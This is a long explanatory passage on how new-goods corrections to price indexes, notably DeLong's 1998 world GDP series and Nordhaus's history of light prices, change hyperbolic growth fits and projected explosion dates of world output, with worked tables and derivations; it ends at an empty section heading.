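# How corrections for new goods change the fitted acceleration of world output

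## World output, price indexes and accelerating growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the total output of the world economy in a year. It is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value that producers in that country add by making goods and services. Economic historians have estimated GWP for dates as far back as a million years ago, and some researchers have fitted curves to those estimates to judge whether growth might one day speed up sharply. Quantities of different goods can't be added directly, so the estimates add up their values in money, and the value of money changes from year to year.

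Nominal output is output valued at the prices of its own year, and real output is the same output valued at the prices of one fixed year. If every price doubles while people make and buy the same amounts of everything, nominal output doubles and real output does not change. Statisticians use a price index, which measures the average change in prices, to convert nominal output to real output. They follow the prices of many goods, average the changes with more weight on the goods people spend more on, and divide nominal output by the result.

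World totals need a second adjustment, because a dollar buys more in some countries than in others. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, a series that runs from the year 1 to 2025, therefore uses "international dollars", each of which should buy "the same quantity and quality of goods and services" in any country and any year. The series uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards. For earlier years, its compilers work backwards from the 1990 level, using growth rates from two databases that descend from the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. So if the measured growth of the industrial era is too low, every earlier figure in such a chain is too high relative to the present.

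There are hardly any prices to index for the distant past. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, starts its GWP series at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars. That is 4 million people times $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived barely above that level until 1800, so until then GWP growth was mostly population growth. By 2019 GWP had reached $74 trillion. Price indexes, and the errors they introduce, mainly affect the last two centuries of the series.

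### What a price index misses

A new good is a good, or a quality of a good, that buyers could not get at any price in the earlier of the two years being compared. For example, households in an invented economy have $100 to spend in each year, and telephone calls, the only new good, go on sale in the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves, $1 each in both years | 60 | 96 |
| Letters, $1 each in both years | 40 | 0 |
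| Calls, $0.10 each | not on sale | 40 |
| Money spent | $100 | $100 |

An index that compares only goods on sale in both years covers bread and letters. Neither price changed, so the index shows no inflation, and dividing the $100 of spending by it gives zero real growth. Yet the households sent as many messages as before and had 36 more loaves. If a call is exactly as good as a letter, the second year's purchases would have cost $136 at the first year's prices, so real growth was 36%. On the same assumption, the first year's purchases would have cost only $64 at the second year's prices, which puts real growth at 56%.

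The price index misses the gain between a year in which a call had no price and a year in which it cost ten cents. It records only later changes, such as a fall from ten cents to eight, once statisticians have added calls to their list. Economists fill the gap with an imagined price, the lowest that would have kept every buyer away in the first year. In the example that price is $1, because at any lower price some people would have switched from letters.

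Nobody observes that price outside an invented example. It depends on how readily buyers replace one good with another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If a call lets a parent hear a child's voice and letters can't quite replace that, the imagined price is above $1 and the gain is larger. If callers find the line crackly and would rather write, the gain is smaller. A new-goods correction, which revises growth upward to count such gains, is therefore always an estimate based on an assumption about substitution, and reasonable people can arrive at very different sizes for it.

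### Fast growth, rising growth and hyperbolic growth

An economy can grow fast without accelerating, and an accelerating economy may or may not reach infinite output in a finite time. Three more invented economies illustrate these cases. The first grows at a constant 5% a year. The second starts at 1% a year and gains one percentage point each time its output doubles, so its growth rate goes from 1% to 2%, 3% and 4%. The third also starts at 1%, but its growth rate doubles each time its output doubles, going from 1% to 2%, 4% and 8%. The number of years each economy needs to double its output is about 70 divided by its percentage growth rate.

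| Doublings of output | Steady 5% growth | One point more per doubling | Growth rate doubled per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 years | 70 years | 70 years |
| 2 | 28 | 105 | 105 |
| 5 | 70 | 160 | 136 |
| 10 | 140 | 205 | 139.9 |
| 20 | 280 | 252 | 139.9999 |

Steady growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. At 5% a year, which is historically high for the world as a whole, output grows about a thousandfold in 140 years without accelerating.

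The economy whose growth rate rises by one percentage point with each doubling of output accelerates without limit, and its hundredth doubling takes about eight months. But its successive doublings take 70 years, then a half of 70, a third of 70, a quarter of 70 and so on, and the sum of these times grows without bound. Output therefore becomes huge but is finite at every date. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that a 1988 model of population and technology by the demographer Ronald Lee belongs to this family, and that growth in it can get ever faster without ever reaching infinity.

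If the growth rate rises in proportion to output, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 70 years, the second 35 and the third 17.5. However many doublings are added, the total stays below 140 years, so output passes every finite level before year 140. This is hyperbolic growth, and year 140 is the curve's explosion date.

The growth rate need not double for this to happen. It happens at any constant value above 0 of the scale exponent B, the percentage by which the growth rate rises when output rises by one percent. B is 1 in the last of the invented economies and 0 in exponential growth. When B is constant and above 0, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total time for all the doublings is finite. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling takes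 about 68% as long as the last, and all future doublings together take a little over three times as long as the next one.

No real economy can become infinite, so a fitted hyperbola must fail before its explosion date. Forecasters who use one are interested in the growth leading up to that date. A takeoff extrapolation extends the curve some way beyond the data to predict a period of growth far faster than any on record. Roodman's fit has a median explosion year of 2047, and he uses a straight-line version of the extrapolation to estimate a GWP of $500 trillion for 2037, ten times the 2007 level.

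### The population forecast of 1960

In November 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that people differ from flies because they communicate and form coalitions, and a larger coalition may do better against nature than a smaller one. So in their model, the growth rate rises with the number of people.

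They then gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found the curve with the smallest squared errors. On this curve, world population equals 179 billion divided by the 0.99th power of the number of years left until late 2026. The points lay about 7% from the curve on average, and they gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. They chose the 13th as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, according to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

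Because 0.99 is so close to 1, the population in the formula roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves. The scale exponent B was almost exactly 1, so a population one percent larger grew about one percent faster. Fits to later data varied more. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports powers between 0.7 and 1, which correspond to B from 1 to about 1.4.

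The paper expresses confidence in its date. It calculates that Charlemagne could have found the date to within 300 years with the evidence of his time, and Napoleon to within 30. Its own extrapolation extends only 4% beyond the last observation. Here is the curve next to the population milestones in Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), with the curve's values calculated for the middle of each year.

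| Year | 1960 curve | Our World in Data |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.58 billion | 0.595 billion |
| 1805 | 0.85 billion | 1 billion |
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 2022 | 42 billion | 8 billion |

The forecast held up for a generation. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a paper called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the table supports this. Accounts differ on when population began to miss the forecast. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* describes the divergence as evident from the late 1970s, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), written just before the forecast date, puts population falling behind the curve around 1993. Both can be right if the earlier date refers to the growth rate and the later one to the number of people, since the curve takes years to catch up with a population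 that is ahead of it.

The growth rate had peaked long before, at 2.3% a year in 1963 according to Our World in Data, or at 2.1% in 1968 according to Roodman. If it had followed the curve, it would have kept climbing, to about 23% a year by the middle of 2022. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which relays United Nations projections, gives growth of 0.83% for 2026 and a population of 8.3 billion on 1 July. The curve gives more than 470 billion for that day. Moving doomsday to 2032, the far end of its margin of error, still gives about 30 billion. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

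So a close fit over two thousand years did not keep the curve accurate over a stretch of 66 years. The same could happen to a hyperbola extended through GWP, and Roodman says the episode should instil humility. He still sees a reason to pursue the question, because total output has slowed less than population has, as people have fewer children and each person produces more.

### What a correction could change

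GWP growth is roughly population growth plus growth in output per person. Because population is heading for a peak, any further acceleration of GWP has to come from output per person, which is the part of the record that depends on price indexes and changes when they are corrected for new goods. The best-known revision of this kind is the economist J. Bradford DeLong's 1998 series, which multiplies the rise in output per person between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four. Several long-run growth curves use his figures.

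Correcting for new goods raises measured growth, but it does not necessarily raise B, the fitted acceleration. A fourfold correction, spread evenly over the two centuries after 1800, adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth in every year of that period and nothing before it. Its effect on B depends on how the extra growth is distributed between the years when the economy was small and the years when it was large. The projected explosion date depends on both B and the growth rate when the data end, so the correction could bring the date nearer even if it lowered B.

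## How DeLong's corrected world GDP series was built

DeLong's table has a column labelled "ex-Nordhaus", after the Yale economist William Nordhaus, which gives world output without the new-goods correction. Nordhaus tried to measure how much price indexes miss by following a single service, artificial light, through its whole history. DeLong cited that work as perhaps the best argument for revising growth upwards, but he did not take the size of his correction from Nordhaus's data.

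### The price of light

Unlike most modern purchases, light already had a price in 1800. Nordhaus (1994) chose it for *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* because candles and bulbs provide the same thing, illumination. Light output is measured in lumens, and a traditional 60-watt bulb gives about 860. A lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour. Nordhaus calculated how much light each device gave for the energy it used, and the website Human Progress lists some of the results.

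| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

A conventional index tracks the prices of lamp oil, gas and electricity, and ignores how much light they provide. A kilowatt-hour gave about 2,600 lumen-hours in 1883 and 14,200 in 1990, so an index of electricity prices misses a more than fivefold gain. A conventional index also misses the roughly tenfold gain in light per unit of energy from the change from gas to electric light.

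Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in their *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, report that light in 1992 cost about one three-hundredth of what it had cost in 1800, without adjusting for general inflation. In a study in the volume they edited, Nordhaus compared this fall with a conventional price index for light and found that the index overstates the growth in the price by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century. The conventional index therefore rose three- to fivefold while the price of light itself fell by more than 99%. Even the lower factor, 900, corresponds to an average error of about 3.6% a year.

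Nordhaus also measured the price of light in working time, which avoids having to estimate what a dollar was worth. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) republishes that series, which runs from 100,000 BCE to 1992. Neither measure includes everything households gained. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that people with electric light no longer spent time trimming wicks and cleaning lamps, and that cheap light let them read or work in the evening.

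### From light to wages

Nordhaus had no comparable history for purchases other than light. He sorted goods and services into three groups by how much technology had changed them. The least changed group included food eaten at home, and the most changed included transport, home entertainment and medical care. He then assumed a yearly error in the price index for each group and calculated how real wages would have grown between 1800 and 1992 without those errors. Bresnahan and Gordon describe this part as speculative.

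Some evidence was available for the group that had changed most. In the same volume, Daniel Raff and Manuel Trajtenberg found that the price of an American car of constant quality fell by roughly 5% a year relative to other consumer prices between 1906 and 1940. The US Consumer Price Index did not include cars until 1935, after most of that fall had happened.

Nordhaus gave a low case and a high case. The yearly errors below are the ones Gordon (2021) attributes to each case in *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox*.

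| | Growth in real wages, 1800–1992 | Error in the price index | Implied US income per person in 1800, in 1991 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official data | 13-fold | none assumed | $1,300 |
| Low case | 40-fold | 0.5% a year | $430 |
| High case | 190-fold | 1.4% a year | $90 |

The last column gives an objection from Charles Hulten, the economist who discussed the paper at the conference. He divided American disposable income in 1991, about $17,200 a person, by each of the growth factors. One result is $90 a year, which nobody could have lived on. Gordon repeats the exercise with household income and gets $143 for 1800, or 39 cents a day, which would have bought the household 1.3 pounds of potatoes and nothing else. He then assumes that official statistics would show no growth before 1800 and extends the high case back to 1569, the last year of the painter Pieter Bruegel's life. Household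 income falls to $5.59 a year, yet the townspeople in Bruegel's paintings look well fed and well dressed, and have solid houses behind them.

Gordon concludes that official price indexes must at some time have understated price increases for some large categories of spending. He tested this on clothes, using Sears mail-order catalogues. Between 1914 and 1993 the official index for clothing rose 7.6-fold, while the price of the median dress in the catalogue rose 32.7-fold. The catalogue descriptions give no sign that dresses improved, and the earlier ones had more silk and trimming. A price index that Gordon adjusted for the features of each dress also rose much faster than the official one. A companion study of rents found the same kind of error. If he is right, official statistics overstate growth in clothing and housing but understate it in lighting and transport, and the correction for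 consumption as a whole is smaller than new goods alone would suggest.

Bresnahan and Gordon add two reasons why Nordhaus's cases may be too high. First, tastes change along with goods. A family in a modern suburb would be stranded without a car, but a family of 1895 lived within walking distance of shops and neighbours and would have valued one less. Second, light, computer speed and horsepower have diminishing returns. People who can afford a thousand times more light use most of it for things that matter less to them than reading after dark did to their ancestors.

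### A quarter of spending on old goods

DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) starts from a thought experiment. DeLong writes that he would be very unhappy to keep his income but lose the right to buy any kind of good that people did not make before 1800. Maddison's method values past output at recent prices, so it treats such a ban as no loss. DeLong does not use light prices or either of Nordhaus's wage cases.

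To estimate the loss, DeLong uses growth models in which the range of goods expands. In some of these models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of goods the economy can produce. He judges that about three-quarters of world spending goes to commodities that did not exist in 1800, but gives no breakdown of the figure. He writes that he uses this share "somewhat arbitrarily" to set a fourfold correction.

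If people spread their spending evenly over all goods and a quarter of it still goes to goods that existed in 1800, there are now four times as many goods as there were then. Whether this makes people four times better off depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is 2, a 1% rise in the price of one good relative to another makes buyers cut their relative purchases of it by 2%.

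Suppose a household has $100, every good costs $1, and the elasticity of substitution σ between any two goods is 2. In the standard model of such preferences, one finds the value of a basket by taking the square root of each quantity, adding the roots and squaring the total. With one good on sale, the household buys 100 units, and the basket's value is 100. With four goods, it buys 25 of each, and the value is (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = 400. The household's real consumption has quadrupled, although its budget and the prices are the same and a conventional price index would show no change.

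For other values of σ, the model raises each quantity to the power (σ − 1)/σ, adds the results and raises the sum to the power σ/(σ − 1). This implies that a good's share of spending is proportional to its price raised to the power 1 − σ. The cost of living is the sum of those price terms over all goods, raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). Call the share of today's spending that goes on old goods s. Then the terms for the old goods make up a fraction s of the sum, so the new goods have made the sum 1/s times larger. The cost of living is therefore lower than it would be without them, and the household's money goes further by this factor:

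gain from new goods = (1/s)^(1/(σ − 1))

This is a simple case of Feenstra's formula, named after the economist Robert Feenstra. Its advantage is that it doesn't require knowing what a telephone would have cost in 1800, because a new good that people value highly takes a large share of their spending. Bresnahan and Gordon describe how Feenstra and Clinton Shiells used observed spending shares and a few estimated parameters to correct price indexes for American imports.

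DeLong's figure of three-quarters means that s is one quarter, so the gain is 4 to the power 1/(σ − 1), which equals 4 only if σ is 2. The table shows the gain for other values of σ and s. Its last column spreads the gain for s = 1/4 evenly over the years from 1800 to 2000.

| σ | Half of spending on old goods | A quarter | A tenth | Extra growth a year if a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1.4% |
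| 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.35% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.17% |

DeLong gives no estimate of σ, and the right value depends on which goods one compares. Bresnahan and Gordon compare a light blue and a dark blue Ford Escort, which are almost perfect substitutes, so σ is enormous and a new colour adds almost nothing to real output. Jerry Hausman studied Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios for the same volume. He estimated that the lowest price at which nobody would buy the cereal was about twice its actual price, so even a new cereal brought a measurable gain.

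Hausman's result also shows one way the formula tends to overstate the gain from new goods. The model behind it has no price at which demand for a good falls to zero, because some buyers keep buying a little of every good however expensive it becomes. Part of the calculated gain comes from these imaginary purchases at very high prices.

Estimates of σ from products in one supermarket aisle or one class of imports compare close substitutes, so they should be higher than the σ DeLong needs. His σ measures how readily people would accept more bread, wool and candles in place of everything invented since 1800. Nobody faces that choice in a shop, so purchase data can't measure it directly.

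Nordhaus's low and high cases give some idea of the plausible range. Real wages grow about 3.1 times as much as in the official data in the low case, and 14.6 times as much in the high case. With a quarter of spending on old goods, the formula gives those factors when σ is about 2.2 and 1.5. DeLong's factor of four is therefore near the low case, but a fairly small decrease in σ would raise it to the high case, which Hulten and Gordon found absurd. If σ were 3, the factor would fall to two.

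The share of today's spending that goes to new goods is also uncertain, because it depends on what counts as new. An antibiotic could do something no earlier drug could, but Bresnahan and Gordon say one can think of a radio as a combination of a faster newspaper, a more versatile player piano and a cheaper concert hall. Treating more goods as improved versions of old ones lowers the share. If it is half instead of three-quarters, the fourfold correction becomes twofold at the same σ.

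DeLong also does not adjust for goods that disappeared. Feenstra's full formula compares the share of spending on surviving goods today with their share in 1800. If a tenth of spending in 1800 went on goods no longer sold, the factor at σ = 2 is 3.6.

### Population, income and the 1990 anchor

DeLong assembled population and output per person separately. He took population from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. DeLong says that other long-run estimates are nearly the same, but that this does not make them correct. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, explains that the estimates agree so well because most of them borrow from each other. Kremer relied mainly on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had occasionally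 "pulled figures out of the sky".

DeLong used Maddison's estimates of output per person, in 1990 international dollars, for 1820 to 1992. For earlier dates, he inferred output per person from population growth. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, population grew faster when world income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with about $1,165 more output per person, and the relationship explained 84% of the variation.

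DeLong read this as a Malthusian relationship, in which people raise more children when they produce more than they need to survive. On that view, slow population growth in the past is evidence of low income. A population that grew by 0.1% a year would have had about $117 more income per person than one that did not grow.

This stretches the relationship a long way, because in DeLong's own figures population grew by roughly 0.4% to 1.1% a year between 1850 and 1940 but by an average of only 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to 1345. It also means that before 1820 both parts of the output estimate, population and output per person, come from the same population series. Without the new-goods correction, the calculation gives output per person of $344 in 10,000 BCE, $404 in the year 1, $331 in 1300 and $722 in 1800.

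DeLong published three columns of gross world product. The ex-Nordhaus column multiplies income per person by population, and the preferred column adds the new-goods correction. The third column, "Constant Pre-1500 GDP per Capita", keeps the correction but replaces the Malthusian calculation with Maddison's assumption that income was flat until 1500 and then grew very slowly until 1820. Without the correction, its flat income of $115 a year would be about $426. Comparing curves fitted to the preferred and constant columns therefore tests the effect of the Malthusian calculation, but not of the correction.

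The new-goods correction lowers the output estimates for years before 1990. All three columns are in 1990 dollars and have the same 1990 figure, $5,204 per person, so faster growth since 1800 means lower output in 1800. GWP in the table is in billions of dollars, and the correction factor is preferred output divided by ex-Nordhaus output.

| Year | Population (millions) | Ex-Nordhaus GWP | Preferred GWP | Constant pre-1500 GWP | Correction factor |
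|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 1.38 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 170 | 68.7 | 18.5 | 19.5 | 0.27 |
| 1000 | 265 | 131 | 35.3 | 30.4 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 425 | 218 | 58.7 | 48.7 | 0.27 |
| 1800 | 900 | 650 | 175 | 189 | 0.27 |
| 1850 | 1,200 | 946 | 360 | 360 | 0.38 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 2,052 | 1,103 | 1,103 | 0.54 |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 5,379 | 4,082 | 4,082 | 0.76 |
| 1990 | 5,292 | 27,540 | 27,540 | 27,540 | 1 |
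| 2000 | 6,272 | 38,282 | 41,017 | 41,017 | 1.07 |

The correction factor is 0.27 in every year up to 1800. From then on it rises by a constant 0.69% a year, passes 1 in 1990 and reaches 1.07 in 2000. DeLong does not discuss this timing, but the columns follow it closely. The factor rises 3.97-fold between 1800 and 2000, so he seems to have rounded the yearly rate that gives exactly four. As a simplification, the correction adds the same growth to 1810 as to 1910, whereas Costa (2001) notes that the largest changes in Nordhaus's price of light came between 1860 and 1950.

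Bresnahan and Gordon describe a thought experiment that happens to give about the same yearly rate. They imagine someone with $1,000 to spend either from the 1893 Sears catalogue at 1893 prices or from the 1993 catalogue at 1993 prices. Official price indexes imply that a person in 1993 needed more than ten times as much money as in 1893 to live equally well. Bresnahan and Gordon guess that most people would name a lower multiple, such as three, five or seven. If the official multiple is ten and the answer is five, the indexes overstate the price rise by a factor of two over the century, or 0.69% a year. But the answer is a guess, and three or seven would give 1.2% or 0.36% a year.

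The columns agree only in 1990, so combining them distorts growth. A series that used preferred output up to 1950 and an uncorrected source from then on would jump by 32% at the join. A series that used ex-Nordhaus output up to 1800 and preferred output from 1850 would show the world economy shrinking by 45% during the early Industrial Revolution.

### Incomes below subsistence

The preferred series puts world output per person in 1300 at $89 a year, or 24 cents a day, compared with Maddison's $400 a year for bare subsistence. So Hulten's objection to Nordhaus applies to DeLong too, even though DeLong chose a factor close to the low case, because the medieval world was far poorer than America in 1800. In the model, $89 is what someone free to buy modern goods at 1990 prices would need to be as well off as the average person in 1300. It can't describe what people ate, because nobody could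 survive on it.

The problem is the assumption that new goods are worth the same proportion of income to rich and poor, which DeLong doubted in the same year. His *How Fast Is Modern Economic Growth?* (1998) discusses the Boskin Commission's conclusion that the US Consumer Price Index overstated inflation by about one percentage point a year. If that error extends back to the Civil War, American productivity has grown 32-fold since then, not eightfold. DeLong accepts that, for people on middle and high incomes, growth was much faster than the statistics show. But he calls the implied income of the average worker after the Civil War "very unreasonable", because people who can't afford modern goods gain little from their invention.

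Because richer households account for a large part of world spending, new goods can make up three-quarters of the total while a poor family still spends most of its money on food. If that family spends 80% of its budget on goods that existed in 1800, the formula gives it a gain of 1.25 at σ = 2, compared with DeLong's average of 4. A single factor for the whole world therefore fits nobody very well, least of all people near subsistence, who were most of humanity until 1800.

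Newberry recommends the ex-Nordhaus column for two other reasons. DeLong admits that the factor is arbitrary, and Newberry thinks publishing the uncorrected figures and mentioning the omission is more honest. Newberry also objects to the thought experiment about pre-1800 goods. He argues that DeLong would miss modern goods because he grew up with them, and that a fair comparison would give DeLong the memories of someone raised around 1800. Newberry doubts that abundance has made people's lives better in proportion.

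The point about memories is a strong objection to the thought experiment but a weaker one to the correction itself, because GWP measures output, not happiness. Leaving antibiotics out of a price index makes the output estimate wrong even if people soon take antibiotics for granted.

### DeLong's later estimates

Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014) is DeLong's reprint of his 1998 paper. In introducing it, he explained that his thinking on several of the issues had changed in sixteen years. The reprint argues at greater length that incomes were low before 1500. Adult men in pre-industrial societies averaged about 63 inches tall, against 69 today, which DeLong takes as a sign of poverty and malnutrition. He also writes cheerfully that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air" from the slow growth of population. The fourfold factor and its explanation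 are unchanged from 1998.

DeLong's newer figures leave the factor out. *How Much Wealthier Are We Today than Our Counterparts of the Past?* (2022) puts average yearly income at $1,200 before farming, $900 from about eight thousand years ago until 1500, and $11,600 in 2010. The 13-fold rise since the agrarian age is close to the 12-fold rise in output per person between 1500 and 2000 in the 1998 table's ex-Nordhaus column, and far below the 47-fold rise in its preferred series. The 2022 figures also put foragers' income a third above that of the farmers who replaced them, based on evidence of healthier skeletons, while the 1998 table has the two at roughly the same level.

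DeLong still thinks such figures leave out something large. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, he measures technology by multiplying average income by the square root of population. He treats luxuries separately, defining them as things that nobody could have owned, used or experienced before, and says he has not found "even a semi-defensible way" to estimate their value.

DeLong (2026), in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, puts people today at about 16 times as rich as their pre-industrial ancestors in necessities and simple conveniences. He then tries multiplying this by 10 for the variety of goods and by 4 for longer lives, which makes them 640 times as rich, but asks what such a number could mean beyond a difference too large to bridge. The formula for new goods gives a factor of 10 at σ = 2 if only a tenth of spending goes on old goods, or at σ = 1.6 if a quarter does.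 Spread over the same two centuries and anchored to 1990, a factor of 10 would put output per person in 1500 at $57 a year.

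## How a correction passes through a hyperbolic growth equation

Researchers who fit hyperbolas to world output start from an equation that links the growth rate to the size of the economy:

g = s·y^B

Here y is output, g is its current growth rate, B is the scale exponent, and s is a positive constant that sets how fast an economy of a given size grows. A new-goods correction changes y, and usually g as well. The effect on the fitted B and the explosion date depends on whether the correction factor is constant, rises with output or rises with the calendar year.

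### The equation and its solution

The growth rate is the yearly increase in output divided by output, so the equation is the same as dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). A teaching page from the MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, solves it by separating the variables, which means moving everything that involves output to one side:

y^−(1+B) dy = s dt

Integrating both sides from today, when output is y₀, to a date t years ahead gives:

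y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

The left side is output raised to a negative power, so it shrinks as output grows. It falls by the same amount, s·B, every year, and therefore reaches zero after a finite time. At that moment output is infinite. Setting the right side to zero gives the time left as y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Since s·y₀^B is today's growth rate, this simplifies to:

time left = 1/(B·g)

An economy that grows at 1% a year with B = 1 has 100 years left. The invented economy in the first section also started at 1%, but it had 140 years because its growth rate rose only when a doubling was complete. At the same starting growth rate, B = 0.5 leaves 200 years. *Historical economic growth trends*, a study of the ex-Nordhaus column by the research group AI Impacts, also gives about 200 years. It finds that doubling the world economy multiplies the yearly increase in output by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75.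 The exponent is 1 + B, so B lies between 0.5, which leaves 200 years at 1% growth, and 0.75, which leaves 133.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman objects to treating B = 1 as the hypothesis to test, because output becomes infinite at a finite date for any B above zero. At 3% growth, that date is 33 years away if B is 1, 67 years if B is 0.5 and 333 years if B is 0.1.

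A second version of the formula is more useful for judging corrections. When T years are left, the growth rate is 1/(B·T), and it is rising by 1/(B·T²) a year. Dividing one by the other leaves T:

time left = growth rate / yearly rise in the growth rate

If growth is 2% a year and is rising by 0.02 percentage points a year, output in the equation becomes infinite in 100 years. B is the yearly rise divided by the square of the growth rate, here 0.0002/0.0004, or 0.5.

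All of this assumes that growth feeds back on itself continuously. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that when its hyperbolic model is run in discrete steps, output becomes enormous but never infinite in finite time.

### Multiplying every year by the same number

Suppose a correction multiplies output in every year by the same factor, c. This leaves the ratio of output between any two years unchanged, so growth rates don't change either. Corrected output, c·y, follows the same equation with the same B, but with s replaced by s·c^(−B). Because B and the growth rates are the same, the explosion date is too.

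DeLong's correction is of this kind before 1800, when his correction factor is always 0.27. Fitting the equation only to dates before 1800 would give the same B and the same date for his preferred and ex-Nordhaus columns, apart from rounding. His absurd-looking incomes of $89 a year don't distort such a fit.

The result depends on fitting output itself. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, test whether the logarithm of GDP follows a power of the time left before the singularity. Multiplying output by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, which bends the line on their graphs. Even a switch from dollars to cents would therefore change the fit, unless the formula includes a constant term, as one of theirs does.

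### A factor that rises with output

New goods might arrive in step with the size of the economy, so that the correction factor rises as some power θ (theta) of output. Corrected output is then a constant times y^(1+θ), so the correction multiplies every growth rate by 1 + θ. It also divides B by 1 + θ, because the same rise in the growth rate now goes with a larger rise in corrected output. The product B·g therefore stays the same, and so does the explosion date.

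With θ = 0.25, for example, the correction turns an economy growing at 2% with B = 0.5 into one growing at 2.5% with B = 0.4. In both cases, the equation gives infinite output after 100 years. The corrected economy grows faster at every date before then, but has a lower B.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* gives an example of this relationship. It treats world GDP as roughly the square of world population, and its GDP curve is a hyperbola with an exponent of 2. If population follows a hyperbola with B = 1, its square has B = 0.5 and reaches infinity on the same date. Roodman derives a more general version for an economy with several inputs, in which output reaches infinity at the same time as the inputs but has its own scale exponent.

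In DeLong's uncorrected figures, output rises roughly as the square of population. Between 1500 and 2000, his uncorrected (ex-Nordhaus) output rose as the 1.92 power of population, and his preferred output, which includes the correction, rose as the 2.43 power. A lower B in the preferred column could therefore simply reflect a measure that counts more growth over the same history. Concluding that the corrected history is less explosive would also require a later singularity date.

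### A constant addition to the growth rate

Now suppose that the correction adds the same amount, m, to the growth rate in every year. The factor grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. Growth goes from g to g + m, but its yearly rise in percentage points is exactly what it was. By the second formula, the time left becomes longer, because the growth rate has gone up and the yearly rise has not:

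fitted time left = (1 + m/g) × the original time left

fitted B = B × (g/(g + m))²

B falls for two reasons. The same rise in percentage points is proportionally smaller when growth starts from a higher rate, and output grows more over the same period. Although the correction adds 0.7 points a year to growth, a hyperbola fitted to the corrected data explodes later.

The table is based on an invented economy that follows the equation exactly, with B = 0.5 and an explosion in 2100. The correction adds 0.7 percentage points to its growth in every year. For each date, the table shows what a forecaster would conclude by matching a hyperbola to the corrected growth rate and its yearly rise.

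| Year | True growth | Corrected growth | Fitted B | Fitted explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1% | 1.7% | 0.17 | 2240 |
| 2000 | 2% | 2.7% | 0.27 | 2135 |
| 2050 | 4% | 4.7% | 0.36 | 2109 |
| 2090 | 20% | 20.7% | 0.47 | 2100 |

Corrected output still becomes infinite in 2100. It equals the original output multiplied by a factor that grows about fourfold between 1900 and 2100. Both are finite before 2100, so their product is too. As 2100 approaches, the original output grows without limit while the factor stays near a fixed value, so the product also grows without limit. The same argument works for any factor that stays between two positive numbers. To move the true date, a factor would have to become infinite sooner, or shrink towards zero fast enough to cancel the growth in output. A factor that rises as a power of output becomes infinite only when output does, so it leaves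 the date unchanged.

The correction changes the fitted date but not the real one. The forecaster of 1900 is wrong by 140 years because the fit assumes that B stays at its low early value. In the corrected series, B rises from 0.17 towards 0.5 as the extra 0.7 points become a trivial part of growth.

The opposite mistake is possible if corrected output follows the equation but statisticians publish growth figures 0.7 percentage points too low. In 2000 they would report 1.3% instead of 2%, and a forecaster using their figures would estimate B at 1.18 and predict an explosion in 2065, 35 years too early. If the growth rates of two series differ by a constant, at most one series can be an exact hyperbola. The mathematics doesn't determine which measure of output the growth law should apply to.

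Roodman's version of the equation adds a constant term to s·y^B. This term can absorb part of a constant extra growth rate if the extra growth runs through the whole sample. DeLong's extra growth doesn't meet this condition because it begins in 1800.

### A correction that begins in 1800

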